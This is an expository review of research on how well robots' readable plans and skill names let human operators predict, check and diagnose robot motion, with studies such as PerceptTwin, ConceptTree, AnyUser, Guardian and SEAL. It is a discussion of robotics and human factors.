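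*IBES*, a paper on writing instructions from such data, reports a segmentation test in which people marked an average of 4.6 large and 12.0 small units in a scenario with a notebook, and 6.1 large and 18.1 small units in one with a pump. That is about three small units for each large one. The mug job has four skill names, close to the number of large units, and roughly 30 movement phrases, well above the number of small ones. Movement phrases may therefore divide the activity more finely than people would, though the comparison is loose because the scenarios were different jobs of different lengths.

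People often perceive a new event when the place, the time or the goal changes, according to *Neural state changes during movie watching relate to episodic memory*. But a change of place need not start a new event if the goal stays the same. *Episodes, events, and models*, a theoretical review, gives the example of someone walking across town to meet a friend for a drink. The walk remains one event until the person arrives, although the streets keep changing. Similarly, an observer may see "put the mug in the fridge" as one event even if the robot crosses the kitchen to do it.

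*Effects of cues to event segmentation on subsequent memory* cites studies in which people whose unit boundaries agreed better with those of a comparison group remembered the activity better. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that labelling a robot's motion with skill names would help an operator remember it.

Robin Vallacher and Daniel Wegner studied how people describe their own actions. Like Davidson's example of the light switch, their theory of action identification starts from the many descriptions of a single action, which range from its details to its purpose. In *That's easy for you to say*, Vallacher, Wegner and Somoza (1989) asked people to give a speech to an audience that was either easy or difficult to persuade. They led some speakers to think about the purpose of the speech and others to think about its details. Speakers made fewer errors and were more satisfied with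 their performance when they thought about the purpose with an easy audience or the details with a difficult one.

Skill names might suit routine jobs, and finer detail might suit jobs that are going badly, if people who watch robots are like people who give speeches. This analogy may not hold, because the speakers were performing an action themselves, while an operator is judging a robot's.

In another experiment, described in *The emergence of action*, Wegner and colleagues had some people drink coffee from unwieldy cups, which made them think about the details of drinking. These people were more likely than those with normal cups to accept a suggestion that drinking coffee really meant seeking stimulation, or avoiding it, and they then turned their music up or down to match. An operator puzzling over an awkward arm movement might also accept the label on the screen too readily. This is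 a guess, since nobody in the experiment was watching a robot.

### Predicting whether a plan will work

A name that matches how people think can also bring in assumptions that are true of people but false of the robot. *PerceptTwin* (Gauthier, Morin and Paull, 2026) describes this possibility in a plan for putting a mug in a fridge.

PerceptTwin turns a robot's map of a room into a simulation. For each object, the map contains a description, pictures and a point cloud, which is a set of points in space measured by the robot's depth camera. The software finds or generates a 3D model of each object and uses the point cloud to place it. A language model then matches each object with the skills that apply to it, such as opening for a fridge. After that, the simulated robot can try out a plan.

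To test whether this helps people, Gauthier and colleagues asked 93 participants to predict whether plans would succeed. Each participant saw an ordinary picture of the scene, along with either a video of the point cloud from several angles or a video of the plan running in the simulation. The questions were either "logic" questions, where the robot could carry out every skill but the result might be wrong, or "consistency" questions, where the robot couldn't carry out the plan because it violated a precondition or had some other structural fault.

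| Scene | Plan | Type of question |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks | Rearrange a tower, with the right result | Logic |
| Blocks | Rearrange a tower, with the wrong result | Logic |
| Blocks | Pick up every block before putting any down | Consistency |
| Cones | Put a tall cone on a dumpster, with a robot that is too short | Consistency |
| Kitchen | Open something while already holding an object | Consistency |

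Participants' accuracy on the consistency questions rose by up to 18% with the simulation, a statistically significant improvement. Accuracy on the logic questions also rose, but not significantly. There were only two logic questions, so the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

Gauthier and colleagues don't say whether the 18% increase is in percentage points or relative to the accuracy with the other video. If that accuracy were 60%, for example, the first would give 78% and the second about 71%.

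Their explanation is that people read skill names as if a person were going to perform them. Participants knew that the robot had one arm, but most people can open a fridge while holding a mug, so "pick up" followed by "open" sounds fine. That order is the fault in the swapped plan above, and a reader who goes by the names alone has no particular reason to question the second line.

The explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't establish it. The simulation could display an explicit error message when a skill failed, so some participants may have read the answer. For that reason, Gauthier and colleagues expected a strong effect on these questions. All three consistency plans also failed, so anything that made people more pessimistic would have raised their scores. The plan with the cone failed because of the robot's height, so the number of hands can't explain errors there.

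A follow-up could show one group the same simulated runs without error messages and give another group the skill names with their preconditions, such as "open the fridge (needs an empty hand)". If the preconditions helped as much as the video, operators wouldn't need a simulation to catch this kind of mistake.

### Letting software check the conditions

PerceptTwin stores preconditions for each skill and checks them as the simulated robot goes through the plan. The check compares a list of conditions with a list of facts, so no one has to picture hands performing the skill. The table shows some of these preconditions.

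| Skill | Preconditions in PerceptTwin |
|---|---|
| Pick up an object | Robot nearby, hand free |
| Open or close an object | Robot nearby, hand free |
| Put an object into a container | Robot nearby, holding the object, container open |
| Slice an object | Robot nearby, holding something to slice with |
| Go to an object | A clear path |

If the swapped mug plan reaches "open the fridge" while the robot is holding the mug, the software stops and returns an error message. This check works only if the software's facts are correct. Yu and colleagues' planner takes them from a simulation, but the same conditions must hold in the real workspace, where a part may have slipped or a sensor may be wrong.

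Preconditions also can't show whether the finished job is what the person wanted. PerceptTwin therefore uses a second language model, the judge, which receives the instruction and a list of what changed between the plan's start and end. In one run, the robot had to put a bell pepper in a cooler. Every skill ran, but the judge reported that the pepper was on top of the cooler instead of inside it. In another run, it flagged that the robot had used a knife within about 0.75 m of a person.

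Gauthier and colleagues tested this feedback on plans written by three OpenAI language models released in 2025. Each model could revise its plan up to five times. The changes in success rate below exclude a task that asked the robot to set off a bomb, which no plan should complete.

| Planner | First plan | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24% | 88% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 8% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0% | 12% |

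The average gain is about 39 percentage points. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones might get more plans right the first time.

The language models seem to have made the same mistake as the human participants. Most of their failures at putting the pepper in the cooler came from violated preconditions, even though the prompt stated that the robot had one arm. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned the human reading of "pick up" from text written by people. If so, a person and a language model checking the same list of names may overlook the same fault, which would make the model less useful as a second opinion.

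The judge made mistakes too. In a task that asked for a tower of yellow, black and blue blocks, it twice rejected a plan because the tower wasn't inside a box, which the instruction didn't require. The researchers checked its final verdicts by hand and found them accurate except in the bomb task, where it used "unsafe" and "incorrect" interchangeably.

All these checks happen before the robot moves. *Jointly Learning Predicates and Actions Enables Zero-Shot Skill Composition* (2026) describes a way to continue them during the motion. Each skill's policy outputs its next movements and, for each upcoming moment, its confidence from 0 to 1 that each condition, such as "the door is open", will hold. Software treats a condition as true if the confidence is above a threshold such as 0.5. It runs the skill until the intended conditions hold or the skill ends for another reason, then plans the next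 step from the updated conditions.

For the mug robot, an operator could watch "door open" rise from 0.1 to 0.9 as the arm pulls. However, the policy predicts this number before the next camera image arrives. It can correct the prediction with each new image, but an overconfident policy could report an open door while the seal is still holding it shut.

### What to say when a skill fails

Suppose the robot stops in front of the counter and the screen shows "pick up the mug: failed". The operator has to find and address the cause, but the skill's name may not help much.

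Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, tested what else people need. They simulated a Fetch robot, which has one arm on a wheeled base, carrying objects such as a milk carton from a dining table to a kitchen counter. They staged 30 failures by combining five objects with six causes. Each participant received one of five kinds of explanation, shown here for an object hidden behind something else.

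| Explanation | Content |
|---|---|
| None | No text |
| Failed action | The robot couldn't find the object |
| Failed action and context | It couldn't find the object because the object is hidden from view |
| Failed action and history | It finished scanning the objects at its location but couldn't find the right one |
| Failed action, context and history | It finished scanning but couldn't find the right object because that object is hidden from view |

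Each participant first watched three successful runs, then six failures without explanations, and then twelve failures with the assigned type of explanation. For each failure, the participant chose the cause and a remedy. Das and colleagues measured how much each person improved from the first set of failures to the second. They recruited 80 people online and left out ten who got everything right without explanations, since these were probably not novices.

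People who read about the context got significantly better at finding the cause than people who read only about actions or had no explanation. They also got better at choosing a remedy than people with no explanation. The earlier paper *Explainable AI for System Failures* (2020) likewise found that non-experts needed context to choose the right remedy.

History also helped, compared with no explanation. If a person knows the robot has finished scanning the table, they can rule out a failure to reach the table. The evidence for remedies is weaker than for causes, because the overall tests for remedies weren't statistically significant and only some of the comparisons between groups were.

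Das and colleagues recommend the fullest explanation, which includes both context and history. This explanation was particularly useful for failures inside the robot's software or hardware, which people can't see in a picture of the kitchen. But with 13 to 15 people in each group, the study doesn't show that context with history is significantly better than context alone.

They then trained a neural network to write the full explanations and tested it in a simulated office it hadn't trained on. Averaged over ten training runs, it produced exactly the right explanation 82% of the time. It had trouble telling "too far away" from "too close to other objects". A person given the wrong explanation might push the mug nearer when they should have cleared space around it. In a second study with 41 people, those who received explanations from the best version of the network identified causes about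 as well as those who received hand-written ones, and significantly better than those who received none. For remedies, the network's advantage over no explanation fell just short of statistical significance.

A longer explanation can be better, at least when the robot has stopped and the person has time to read. While the robot is moving, extra messages may be a burden. In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*, Young, Lian and colleagues (2026) had a four-legged robot guide twelve people along a hallway and speak messages of up to eight words. Two of the participants were blind or visually impaired, and the others wore eye masks.

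One version of the robot described only obstacles, with a message every three seconds. A second added the planned route at the same rate. A third also included the route but used a longer record of recent camera images and spoke every two seconds. Participants generally rated the second version highest for trust and satisfaction. Because the third version differed from the second in both its image record and its pace, the study can't show whether people disliked the pace or something in the content.

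Ratings of explanations also don't measure understanding. The review *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) mentions an experiment by Hase and Bansal in which the explanations people considered good did not necessarily help them predict what a system would do. Das and colleagues' study is better evidence about what an operator would learn, because its participants had to give answers that could be wrong.

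### Rules that show why the robot chose a skill

In Das and colleagues' experiment, the useful part of the explanation was a fact about the scene. A robot can also use such facts to choose a skill, in a form that a person can read before anything fails. *ConceptTree* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in a skill name.

ConceptTree first uses a neural network to convert the camera image into a number between 0 and 1 for each of 11 to 21 named concepts, such as "fridge door open" or "bread inside microwave". A decision tree then compares some of these numbers with thresholds and follows the matching branches to a skill, which a separate controller carries out. A vision-language model labelled each concept as true or false to create the training data, but the robot doesn't need that model when it runs.

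For the mug job, a simple tree might contain these rules:

- If the door is closed and the mug is on the counter, open the fridge.
- If the door is open and the mug is on the counter, pick up the mug.
- If the door is open and the mug is neither on the counter nor in the fridge, place the mug on the shelf.
- If the door is open and the mug is in the fridge, close the fridge.

A list of four skill names describes one run, but each rule applies whenever its conditions hold. A reader can see that none of these rules lets the robot pick up the mug while the door is closed. They can also see that no rule applies if the door swings shut while the robot is holding the mug. If the robot drops the mug on the floor while the door is open, the mug is neither on the counter nor in the fridge, so the robot will try to place a mug it isn't holding. To handle both cases, the rules need another concept,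 "mug in hand".

Wen and colleagues tested their system, ConceptTree, on four tasks with a real Franka arm. They measured how much of each task the robot completed before it first chose a wrong skill. They compared ConceptTree with four other methods. The table includes two of these, a linear rule that adds up weighted values of the same concepts and a vision-language model that chose skills directly. The other two, earlier designs that also used named concepts, scored below ConceptTree on every task. These results are for versions that could also use information from the previous step.

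| Task | ConceptTree | Linear rule | Vision-language model | Average tests per choice in ConceptTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storing fruit and snacks | 95% | 100% | 43% | 3.2 |
| Heating bread | 85% | 80% | 68% | 3.8 |
| Preparing cola | 95% | 87% | 20% | 4.1 |
| Brewing coffee | 37% | 18% | 5% | 5.8 |

A person can follow three to six tests fairly easily. The linear rule used more than 15 weights per skill on average, so its reasons are much harder to follow, even though the concepts have the same names. A readable choice can still be wrong, as in the coffee task, where the robot got through little more than a third of the job before its first mistake.

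The previous step matters because one picture may not be enough. In the bread task, the robot uses some skills more than once and has to account for what it has already done. Without the previous concept values, its score fell from 85% to 36%. A person checking a choice may therefore have to read the values for both the current and previous steps.

The tree helped the researchers debug one failure. The bread was already in the microwave, but the robot chose to open the door instead of closing it. The value for "bread inside microwave" was 0.555, just below the tree's threshold of 0.578. When the researchers changed only this value to 1, the tree chose "close the microwave". They could therefore trace the error to the robot's perception and leave the tree's rules unchanged.

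In the same example, the tree treated 0.555 as a no, although most people would take it to mean that the bread is probably inside. In another task, the threshold for "cabinet door open" was 0.29, so a value of 0.30 would count as open. To interpret these values, an operator needs to see the thresholds, or at least the tree's yes or no, next to the names.

Changing a value also corrects only the current choice. The neural network stays the same, so it may well be wrong about the bread again. Wen and colleagues measured the robot's choices in their experiments, and worked through the corrections themselves as examples. We don't yet know how quickly an ordinary operator would find the wrong value.

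The labels can be wrong, particularly for small visual details. To save money, the researchers had the vision-language model label only the first of every 50 images recorded after a skill began, then copied its labels to the other 49. They report that this worked well in practice, but if a door opened partway through those 50 images, it would still be labelled closed in the rest.

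## What fine control is lost when plans are abstract

"Pick up the mug" can mean grasping it by the handle, the rim or the body. The choice hardly matters if the mug is going on a fridge shelf, but it matters more if the next step is to hang the mug on a hook by its handle, because the gripper may be covering the handle.

Each label z in a plan stands for a set of motions. Let E(z) be the largest error any of those motions produces, measured against the result the task needs, and let T be the largest error the task tolerates. If E(z) ≤ T, every motion in the set does the job, so a person who reads the label knows enough about the outcome. If E(z) > T, at least one motion fails, and the reader can't tell from the label which motion the robot will choose.

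### A mug and a peg

Suppose a robot's commands move its hand in steps of 10 mm along each axis. The hand can then reach only points on a grid, and the nearest point may be up to 5 mm from the target along each axis, or 8.7 mm in a straight line if it is off by 5 mm on all three. An error of that size won't matter for a mug with 3 cm of free shelf around it.

Suppose the robot has to push a peg into a hole that is 0.1 mm wider than the peg. The peg can be off centre by at most 0.05 mm, so a 5 mm miss is a hundred times too large. If the hole could be anywhere, the chance that a grid position is close enough is 1 in 100 on one axis (0.1 mm ÷ 10 mm). For a square peg, which has to line up on two axes, the chance is 1 in 10,000.

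| Step size | Largest miss on one axis | Commands for a 30 cm reach | Mug with 30 mm to spare | Peg with 0.05 mm to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mm | 10 mm | 15 | Always fits | Almost never fits |
| 10 mm | 5 mm | 30 | Always fits | Almost never fits |
| 1 mm | 0.5 mm | 300 | Always fits | Rarely fits |
| 0.1 mm | 0.05 mm | 3,000 | Always fits | Fits, if the arm is exact |

A person could read 15 or 30 commands but not 3,000. Mixing step sizes would shorten the list, since the robot could cover most of the distance in 10 mm steps and finish with at most fifty 0.1 mm steps per axis.

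Real arms are not exact, however. According to its manufacturer, the KUKA arm used to wipe tables in *AnyUser* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) returns to a position to within 0.1 mm, which is twice the error the peg allows. People fit tight pegs partly by feel. When the peg touches the rim, the rim pushes it sideways and the hand gives way. A list of target positions doesn't contain that response, no matter how small the steps are.

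### AnyUser: seven commands for a cleaning robot

AnyUser lets people instruct household robots by drawing on a photograph of the room. The system splits the line wherever it bends by more than 30° or runs for more than about half a metre. For each piece, a neural network picks one of seven commands: go forward, turn 45° or 90° in either direction, check the space under an obstacle, or cover an area. Another module translates the command into wheel or arm movements for the particular robot.

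Yang and colleagues chose a short list of commands partly so that people could audit it. Each command leads to a limited set of low-level behaviours. Someone investigating a failure can also compare the log ("forward, turn 90°, forward") with the drawing.

They also tested how much control the short list takes away. In simulated homes, they changed the size of the turns and forward steps for long tasks (drawings with at least six corners).

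| Turns allowed | Forward step | Pieces that kept to the drawn line | Tasks completed | Tasks completed along the drawn path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 10 cm | 71.8% | 42.3% | 28.1% |
| 45° and 90° (standard) | 5 cm | 76.9% | 46.7% | 33.5% |
| 22.5°, 45° and 90° | 2.5 cm | 79.3% | 45.6% | 35.4% |
| Any angle | 5 cm | 78.4% | 44.1% | 34.2% |

Coarser commands did worse on every measure. Finer commands kept the robot closer to the drawing but slightly reduced the share of tasks it completed. Yang and colleagues attribute this reduction to the longer sequences that finer commands produce, which give small errors more chances to build up. However, the standard and finer versions differ by only one or two points, and the error bars on the main results show simulated, "anticipated" variability, so they don't help rule out chance.

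The tolerances may explain why finer commands helped so little. When mopping a floor, a robot could stray 25 cm from the line and still count as following it. A robot that can head only in multiples of 45° may be off by up to 22.5°, which puts it 19 cm off course after half a metre. With multiples of 90°, it could drift 35 cm over the same distance. The standard commands are therefore roughly good enough for mopping, but a mopping test can't show how much they would hurt performance on a task with a tolerance of a millimetre.

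Yang and colleagues examined a sample of failures on long tasks and attributed 20.8% to a wrong command, which a reviewer could probably spot by comparing the log with the drawing. Another 19.6% came from drift during execution, when the log could correctly show "forward" while a wheel slipped. Most of the rest came from errors in perception or in matching the drawing to the scene. These proportions suggest that people could use the log to explain some failures, but nobody measured how well they could do so. The study's 32 participants gave instructions to real robots but didn't have to diagnose failures. The robots completed 86% to 96% of the tasks, depending on the group.

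### Joint angles, hand poses and forces

Policies that output numbers avoid such large steps, but the form of the numbers still affects how well the robot performs. In *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared joint angles with hand poses and absolute commands with relative ones. They trained more than 500 models and ran over 13,000 trials on real robots.

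The table shows average scores out of 100 for the main comparison, with partial credit included in the real-world tasks. A regression policy learns to predict a single action for each situation. A flow-matching policy turns random noise into an action, which lets it represent several good actions for the same situation.

| Form of the command | Regression policy | Flow-matching policy |
|---|---|---|
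| Hand pose, absolute | 63.4 | 71.9 |
| Hand pose, relative | 78.4 | 82.9 |
| Joint angles, absolute | 71.2 | 79.6 |
| Joint angles, relative | 79.7 | 88.0 |

Relative commands scored 8 to 15 points higher than absolute ones. Joint angles scored higher than hand poses, but by only 1 to 5 points when both were relative. The gap narrowed, and hand poses sometimes scored higher, when a policy had to work on different robots or started from a pretrained model. This makes sense because "10 cm forward", unlike an elbow angle, means the same thing for two arms of different shapes.

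The relative commands in this comparison are all measured from the robot's position at the start of a chunk of actions. Each command could instead be measured from the one before it. Suppose a chunk has 30 commands and each is 0.2 mm too far to the right. The final position is off by 6 mm if each command builds on the last, but by 0.2 mm if they all start from the same position. In real trials, Feng and colleagues found that the shared starting point improved scores by about 10% on average.

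Measuring each command from one starting pose also makes the commands easier to read, because a person doesn't have to add up the earlier movements. The mobile robot in *Pixel* (2026) uses a similar format, with a coordinate frame that the software sets at the start of each chunk. This lets recordings from robots and from people wearing sensors share a format.

Relative commands don't always work better than absolute ones. *EigenDEXplore* (2026), which studies robot hands with many joints, used relative commands that added each change to the previous target. They worked about as well as absolute joint targets in one test setting and much worse in another.

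The results also depend on how the robot learns. Feng and colleagues' policies imitated demonstrations. Azimi, Farrahi and colleagues trained policies by trial and error in simulation, then tested them on a real Franka arm (*Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation*, 2026). Of the four forms of action they compared, joint velocities gave the smoothest motion and the best final performance at picking up and pushing a block. For the picking task, the researchers scaled the velocity commands on the real arm down to a fifth of their simulated size. A person reading the policy's raw output would need that factor to know how fast a joint was about to turn.

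Neither study tested torques. Feng and colleagues left them out because policies need a lot of data to learn them. Earlier studies did test torques, mostly in simulation, and Azimi and colleagues summarise several. Martín-Martín and colleagues had simulated arms follow paths, open doors and wipe surfaces, and Varin and colleagues had them insert pegs, hammer and push. Impedance control, which makes the hand behave as if a spring connected it to its target, did well in both. It lets the hand yield on contact. Schneider and colleagues found that torque commands did worst on a simple two-joint arm, but two studies of walking robots found advantages for torque commands, although the policies needed more practice to learn them.

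The most detailed commands do not always give the best fine control. A policy that outputs torques must compute a response to every small disturbance, while an impedance controller produces much of that response automatically.

Some VLAs now also use force data. ForceVLA (2025), cited by Feng and colleagues, adds a force-aware module to a VLA for contact-heavy tasks. If such a policy still outputs only hand poses, the person checking the plan can't see the contact unless the force readings appear next to the poses.

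### When the robot has no name for the movement it needs

Finer steps don't help if the plan's vocabulary lacks the movement the task needs. Suppose the mug robot can only open, close, pick up and place, and a milk carton too wide to grasp is blocking the shelf. The arm could push the carton aside with the back of its gripper, but no sequence of those four skills will move it, so a planner limited to them can't solve the problem, however good its model of the scene is.

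Developers can add a skill, but someone has to notice that it is missing and build the controller for it. Yang and colleagues say that AnyUser could open a cabinet if it had a new command that combined approaching the handle with pulling it.

Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* that even if a learned policy can make many different movements, a planner can't request most of them when the policy accepts only commands like "reach for the hammer".

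In one example, a robot has confused a mushroom with a hammer. The planner, a vision-language model, may recognise the mistake and tell the robot to drop the mushroom. But the planner can then only repeat "reach for the hammer", and the robot goes back to the mushroom. A planner with a larger vocabulary of commands told its robot to "move right and up to the hammer handle".

To provide that vocabulary, Chen and colleagues had other AI models write new instructions for existing robot recordings. They expanded about 38,000 task descriptions into nearly two million commands at different levels of detail, then trained VLAs on them. These VLAs, called Steerable Policies, also accept combined commands, such as a direction plus the object's position in the camera image.

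The team had a person take the planner's place to find out how much the policy could do with good instructions. The person could change the command during a run, but had to wait at least two seconds between changes so that they couldn't steer the arm continuously. The robot succeeded almost every time when the person could use every kind of command. The team also restricted the person to one kind at a time.

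| Kind of command | Example for the mug robot | Where it worked best |
|---|---|---|
| Task or subtask | "reach for the mug" | Never the best, but reliable for familiar steps |
| Movement | "move left" | Tasks about spatial relations, and the best single kind overall |
| Path or point | "grasp at", followed by image coordinates | Unfamiliar objects |

The experiment supports the argument that task-level language leaves some of a policy's abilities unused. It doesn't show how well an ordinary operator would choose commands, because the person was there to establish the best performance the policy could reach.

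Chen and colleagues then let Gemini 3.0 choose the commands and compared it with the same model limited to subtasks. On multi-step tasks, the version with the full vocabulary got further in every group. The comparison is fairly well controlled, since both versions received the same history of images and commands, but it measures progress through each task rather than how often the robot finished.

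A larger vocabulary can make a plan harder to interpret. The log may switch from "grasp the banana" to "move above" a pair of pixel coordinates, which mean little to a reader until software marks them on the image. Even the simple movement commands aren't literal. When Chen and colleagues' robot receives "move left", it tends to head for an object on the left. This helps it complete tasks, but the operator has to know what is on the table to predict where the hand will go.

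### A slow planner above a fast controller

Like π0.7, most of these systems put a slow planner, which writes readable commands, above a fast controller, which works out the detailed motion.

Whether an abstract plan loses fine control depends on what else the controller receives. If a fixed rule turns the plan's label z into an action, a = f(z), any detail missing from the label is lost. For example, if a command always means 10 mm to the left, the robot will try to move 10 mm even when the camera shows that the hole is 7.3 mm away. If the controller also uses an observation o, such as an image or a force reading, it chooses the action from π(a | o, z) and can fill in details the label leaves out. A planner can then write "insert the peg" without knowing the hole's position to a twentieth of a millimetre, provided the controller can find the hole. This is one reason an abstract layer doesn't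 have to hurt performance. In RT-H, adding a layer of movement phrases improved it.

However, the reader still can't see this detail in the plan. To judge whether the robot can manage the last millimetre, they need the controller's record on similar pegs or live force readings.

The planner's speed limits how quickly it can correct a mistake. In Chen and colleagues' system, Gemini issues a new command every 20 control steps, while a smaller planner they trained issues one every five. If the robot ran at ten steps a second, each of Gemini's commands would last two seconds. A hand moving at 0.2 m/s covers 40 cm in that time, so the controller or a separate safety check, rather than the planner, would have to stop it a centimetre from a glass.

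### Layers that communicate in vectors

A planner can send the controller learned vectors instead of words, as the top layer of Figure's Helix 02 does. These vectors can carry details that would be awkward to put into a sentence, such as the exact curve of a reach, but people can't read them.

Latent actions, learned vectors that stand for movements, also let developers use videos that have no record of motor commands. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe one way to learn them:

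1. A vision-language model receives an image and an instruction and outputs a vector.
2. One network uses the vector and the current image to predict the visual features of the next frame.
3. Another uses the vector to predict where 256 points, spread evenly over the current image, will be in the next frame.
4. Training reduces the errors in both predictions, which pushes the model to put information about movement into the vector.

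The model learned this way from about 240,000 robot recordings and clips of people handling things. It couldn't control a robot, because nothing connected the vectors to motor commands. The team then added a new output layer and trained the model further on a small set of recordings that did include the robot's actions.

Predicting only the next frame can produce a misleading vector. If the fridge light comes on as the door opens, the vector may store the change in brightness as well as the arm's movement. Shi and colleagues had the model predict the moving points too, to focus it on changes in position. With both predictions, the robot succeeded in 77.7% of simulated tasks, compared with 67.8% for frame prediction alone.

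*From Imagined Futures to Executable Actions* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses latent actions to connect a video model's predictions with a robot's movements. A person could watch the predicted video in such a system but couldn't read the latent action vectors that come after it.

### Decoding the vectors

Researchers can find out what a vector contains by training a small network, called a probe, to use the vector to predict something they already know. If the probe succeeds, the vector must contain that information.

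Shi and colleagues trained probes to recover the robot's actual actions from the latent actions of CARE and two earlier methods, CoMo and LAPA. The table shows the probes' squared errors on four groups of simulated tasks.

| Task group | CARE | CoMo | LAPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0.647 | 0.839 | 1.241 |
| Spatial | 0.717 | 0.881 | 0.924 |
| Object | 0.690 | 0.662 | 1.136 |
| Long | 0.643 | 0.754 | 0.741 |

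CARE had the lowest error in every group except Object, where CoMo's was slightly lower. An operator can use these errors to rank the methods, but can't tell from them how far off a decoded movement would be, because they aren't in millimetres or degrees.

In a second test, a network predicted a meaningful label for a recording from the Goal group. With only the first image, it was right 31.0% of the time. Adding the next nine images raised this to 80.4%, while adding nine of CARE's latent actions instead raised it to 84.2%. With latent actions from CoMo and LAPA, it was right 71.2% and 64.1% of the time. CARE's latent actions therefore contained about as much information about the label as the images did.

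The tests show that a trained probe can predict labels from the latent actions, which is a weaker claim than Shi and colleagues' conclusion that the actions are highly interpretable. A person looking at the vector would see only a list of numbers. A developer could run the probe alongside the robot and display its label, but at this accuracy the label would be wrong about one time in six. The probe can also only output labels it was trained on, so an unusual movement would get the closest of those labels.

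In the workshop paper *Making Your Action Policies Interpretable*, Choi, Joo and colleagues (2026) try to build some structure into the policy itself. Many policies start every chunk of actions from the same learned input, called a query. Theirs has a small set of queries, which a component called a router mixes in proportions that depend on the images and the instruction.

For the mug robot, the mixture might be 80% query 3 and 20% query 7 as the hand approaches the mug, then mostly query 5 as the fingers close. After watching enough runs, a person might call query 3 "reach" and query 5 "grasp". These names work only if each query keeps the same role across tasks. *Making Your Action Policies Interpretable* reports that the router chooses the same queries for the same basic movements across tasks, and that the policies also perform better.

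People still choose the names, and they might disagree. One observer may call query 3 "reach", while another who has also seen it active when the hand backs away from the fridge may call it "move with an empty hand". Developers could test the names by having several people name the queries independently, then asking others to predict the robot's next movement from those names.

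## When the stated plan and the motion disagree

A robot's screen may show "pick up the white mug" while its gripper closes on the blue one. The plan was correct and clearly worded, so the person who approved it made no mistake. This is one of three ways a plan can fail the person reading it.

| What went wrong | With the mug robot | Can a person catch it by reading only the plan? |
|---|---|---|
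| The plan is wrong | "Pick up the mug" comes before "open the fridge", and the robot has one arm | Often, if they know the task, the robot and the scene |
| The plan is right, but the motion does something else | The plan is to pick up the white mug, and the hand takes the blue one | No, they have to see the motion or a prediction of it |
| Plan and motion agree, but the plan did not determine the motion | The hand goes to the white mug because of the camera image, and would have done so with any text on the screen | No, and watching ordinary runs doesn't help either |

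A plan that didn't determine the motion is unfaithful even if it was correct. This does no visible harm when things go well, but it matters when someone uses the plan to predict what the robot will do in an unusual situation, or edits the text and expects the arm to move differently.

A written plan can look fine but be wrong about the scene, and a reader needs the camera image to catch the error. Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, studied DeepThinkVLA, a robot-arm VLA that writes a short text about the scene and its next step before each chunk of actions. Another AI model judged DeepThinkVLA's statements about whether it was holding something and found 69% of them correct. The model may usually do better than this, since the team built its dataset from scenes in which repeated attempts contradicted each other. In one case, the text was about placing a moka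 pot on the stove when the gripper was empty.

### Separate checks for plans and movements

Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) trained Guardian, a vision-language model, to look for bad plans and failed movements. To check a plan, Guardian receives the task, the list of steps and a picture of the scene at the start. To check a movement, it receives the task, the current step and pictures from before and after the robot carried out that step.

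About half of the team's 36,000 examples are successes. Recordings of failures are scarce, so the team made the other half by altering successful examples so that they failed. In plans, they put in a wrong object or location, changed the order of steps, deleted a step, or added one that contradicted the rest. Deleting "open the fridge" from the mug plan would be a typical case. In simulated movements, they kept the gripper from closing, made it miss, or sent it to the wrong object or place. They couldn't change the motion in recordings of real robots, so they changed the instruction or replaced the "after" picture with the "before" picture to show no progress.

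The table shows how often Guardian was right on three sets of real-world examples it hadn't trained on, with the number of examples in brackets. For comparison, it also includes GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken.

| Test set | Guardian, movements | GPT-4o, movements | Guardian, plans | GPT-4o, plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboFail | 86% (153) | 80% | 70% (30) | 67% |
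| UR5-Fail | 77% (140) | 77% | 89% (140) | 85% |
| RoboVQA | 85% (357) | 79% | no examples | no examples |

Neither check is consistently easier. RoboFail has only 30 plans, so a measured accuracy of 70% could reflect a true accuracy of about 52% to 83%.

Using separate images from several cameras instead of one raised average accuracy on movements from 72% to 83%, but accuracy on plans only from 82% to 84%. A single camera may not show whether the fingers are around the mug's handle or just in front of it. The small change for plans is expected because the plan examples contain only a front view.

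The team then added Guardian to a working robot system. When it detected a failure, the robot made a new plan or repeated the step, up to three times. Average success on ten unfamiliar simulated tasks rose from 45% to 54%. On a real arm, the team ran three tasks, both undisturbed and with a person moving or swapping objects partway through. Added up over the tasks, the successes were:

| Checker | Undisturbed | With a person interfering |
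|---|---|---|
| None | 34 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| Same vision-language model, no training on failures | 28 of 60 | 25 of 60 |
| Guardian | 44 of 60 | 38 of 60 |

The untrained checker helped when the task was going wrong but did harm when it was going well, presumably because it made the robot redo steps that had worked. An operator who stops the robot at every odd-looking movement could do the same harm.

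Guardian also reports a failed movement only after the robot has made it. Each check takes 4.3 seconds on a high-end processor when Guardian writes out its reasoning, so the report comes too late to keep a dropped mug from breaking. Guardian can also miss failures. In one case, it accepted a grasp although the robot had failed to pick up the plate.

### SEAL: trying out motions before choosing one

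In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) check a motion against the stated plan before the robot carries it out. They trained a VLA to write its whole plan, the steps it has completed and the next step. When the motion was wrong, the text was often still right. In one example, the VLA wrote that the next step was to pick up a can of soup, but the robot grasped the cream cheese.

Their method, SEAL, relies on the fact that the VLA generates actions partly at random, so it can propose several motions for the same text. For the mug robot, it would work like this:

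1. The VLA writes the next step, "pick up the white mug".
2. It proposes ten motions for that step.
3. A simulator plays each motion forward until the VLA is ready to write a new step.
4. A vision-language model, GPT-4o, receives the text, the first image of the run and the predicted final image, and answers whether the step has succeeded.
5. The robot carries out the first motion that gets a yes.

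The second and third steps alternate, because the VLA needs to see the simulated result of one movement before it can choose the next.

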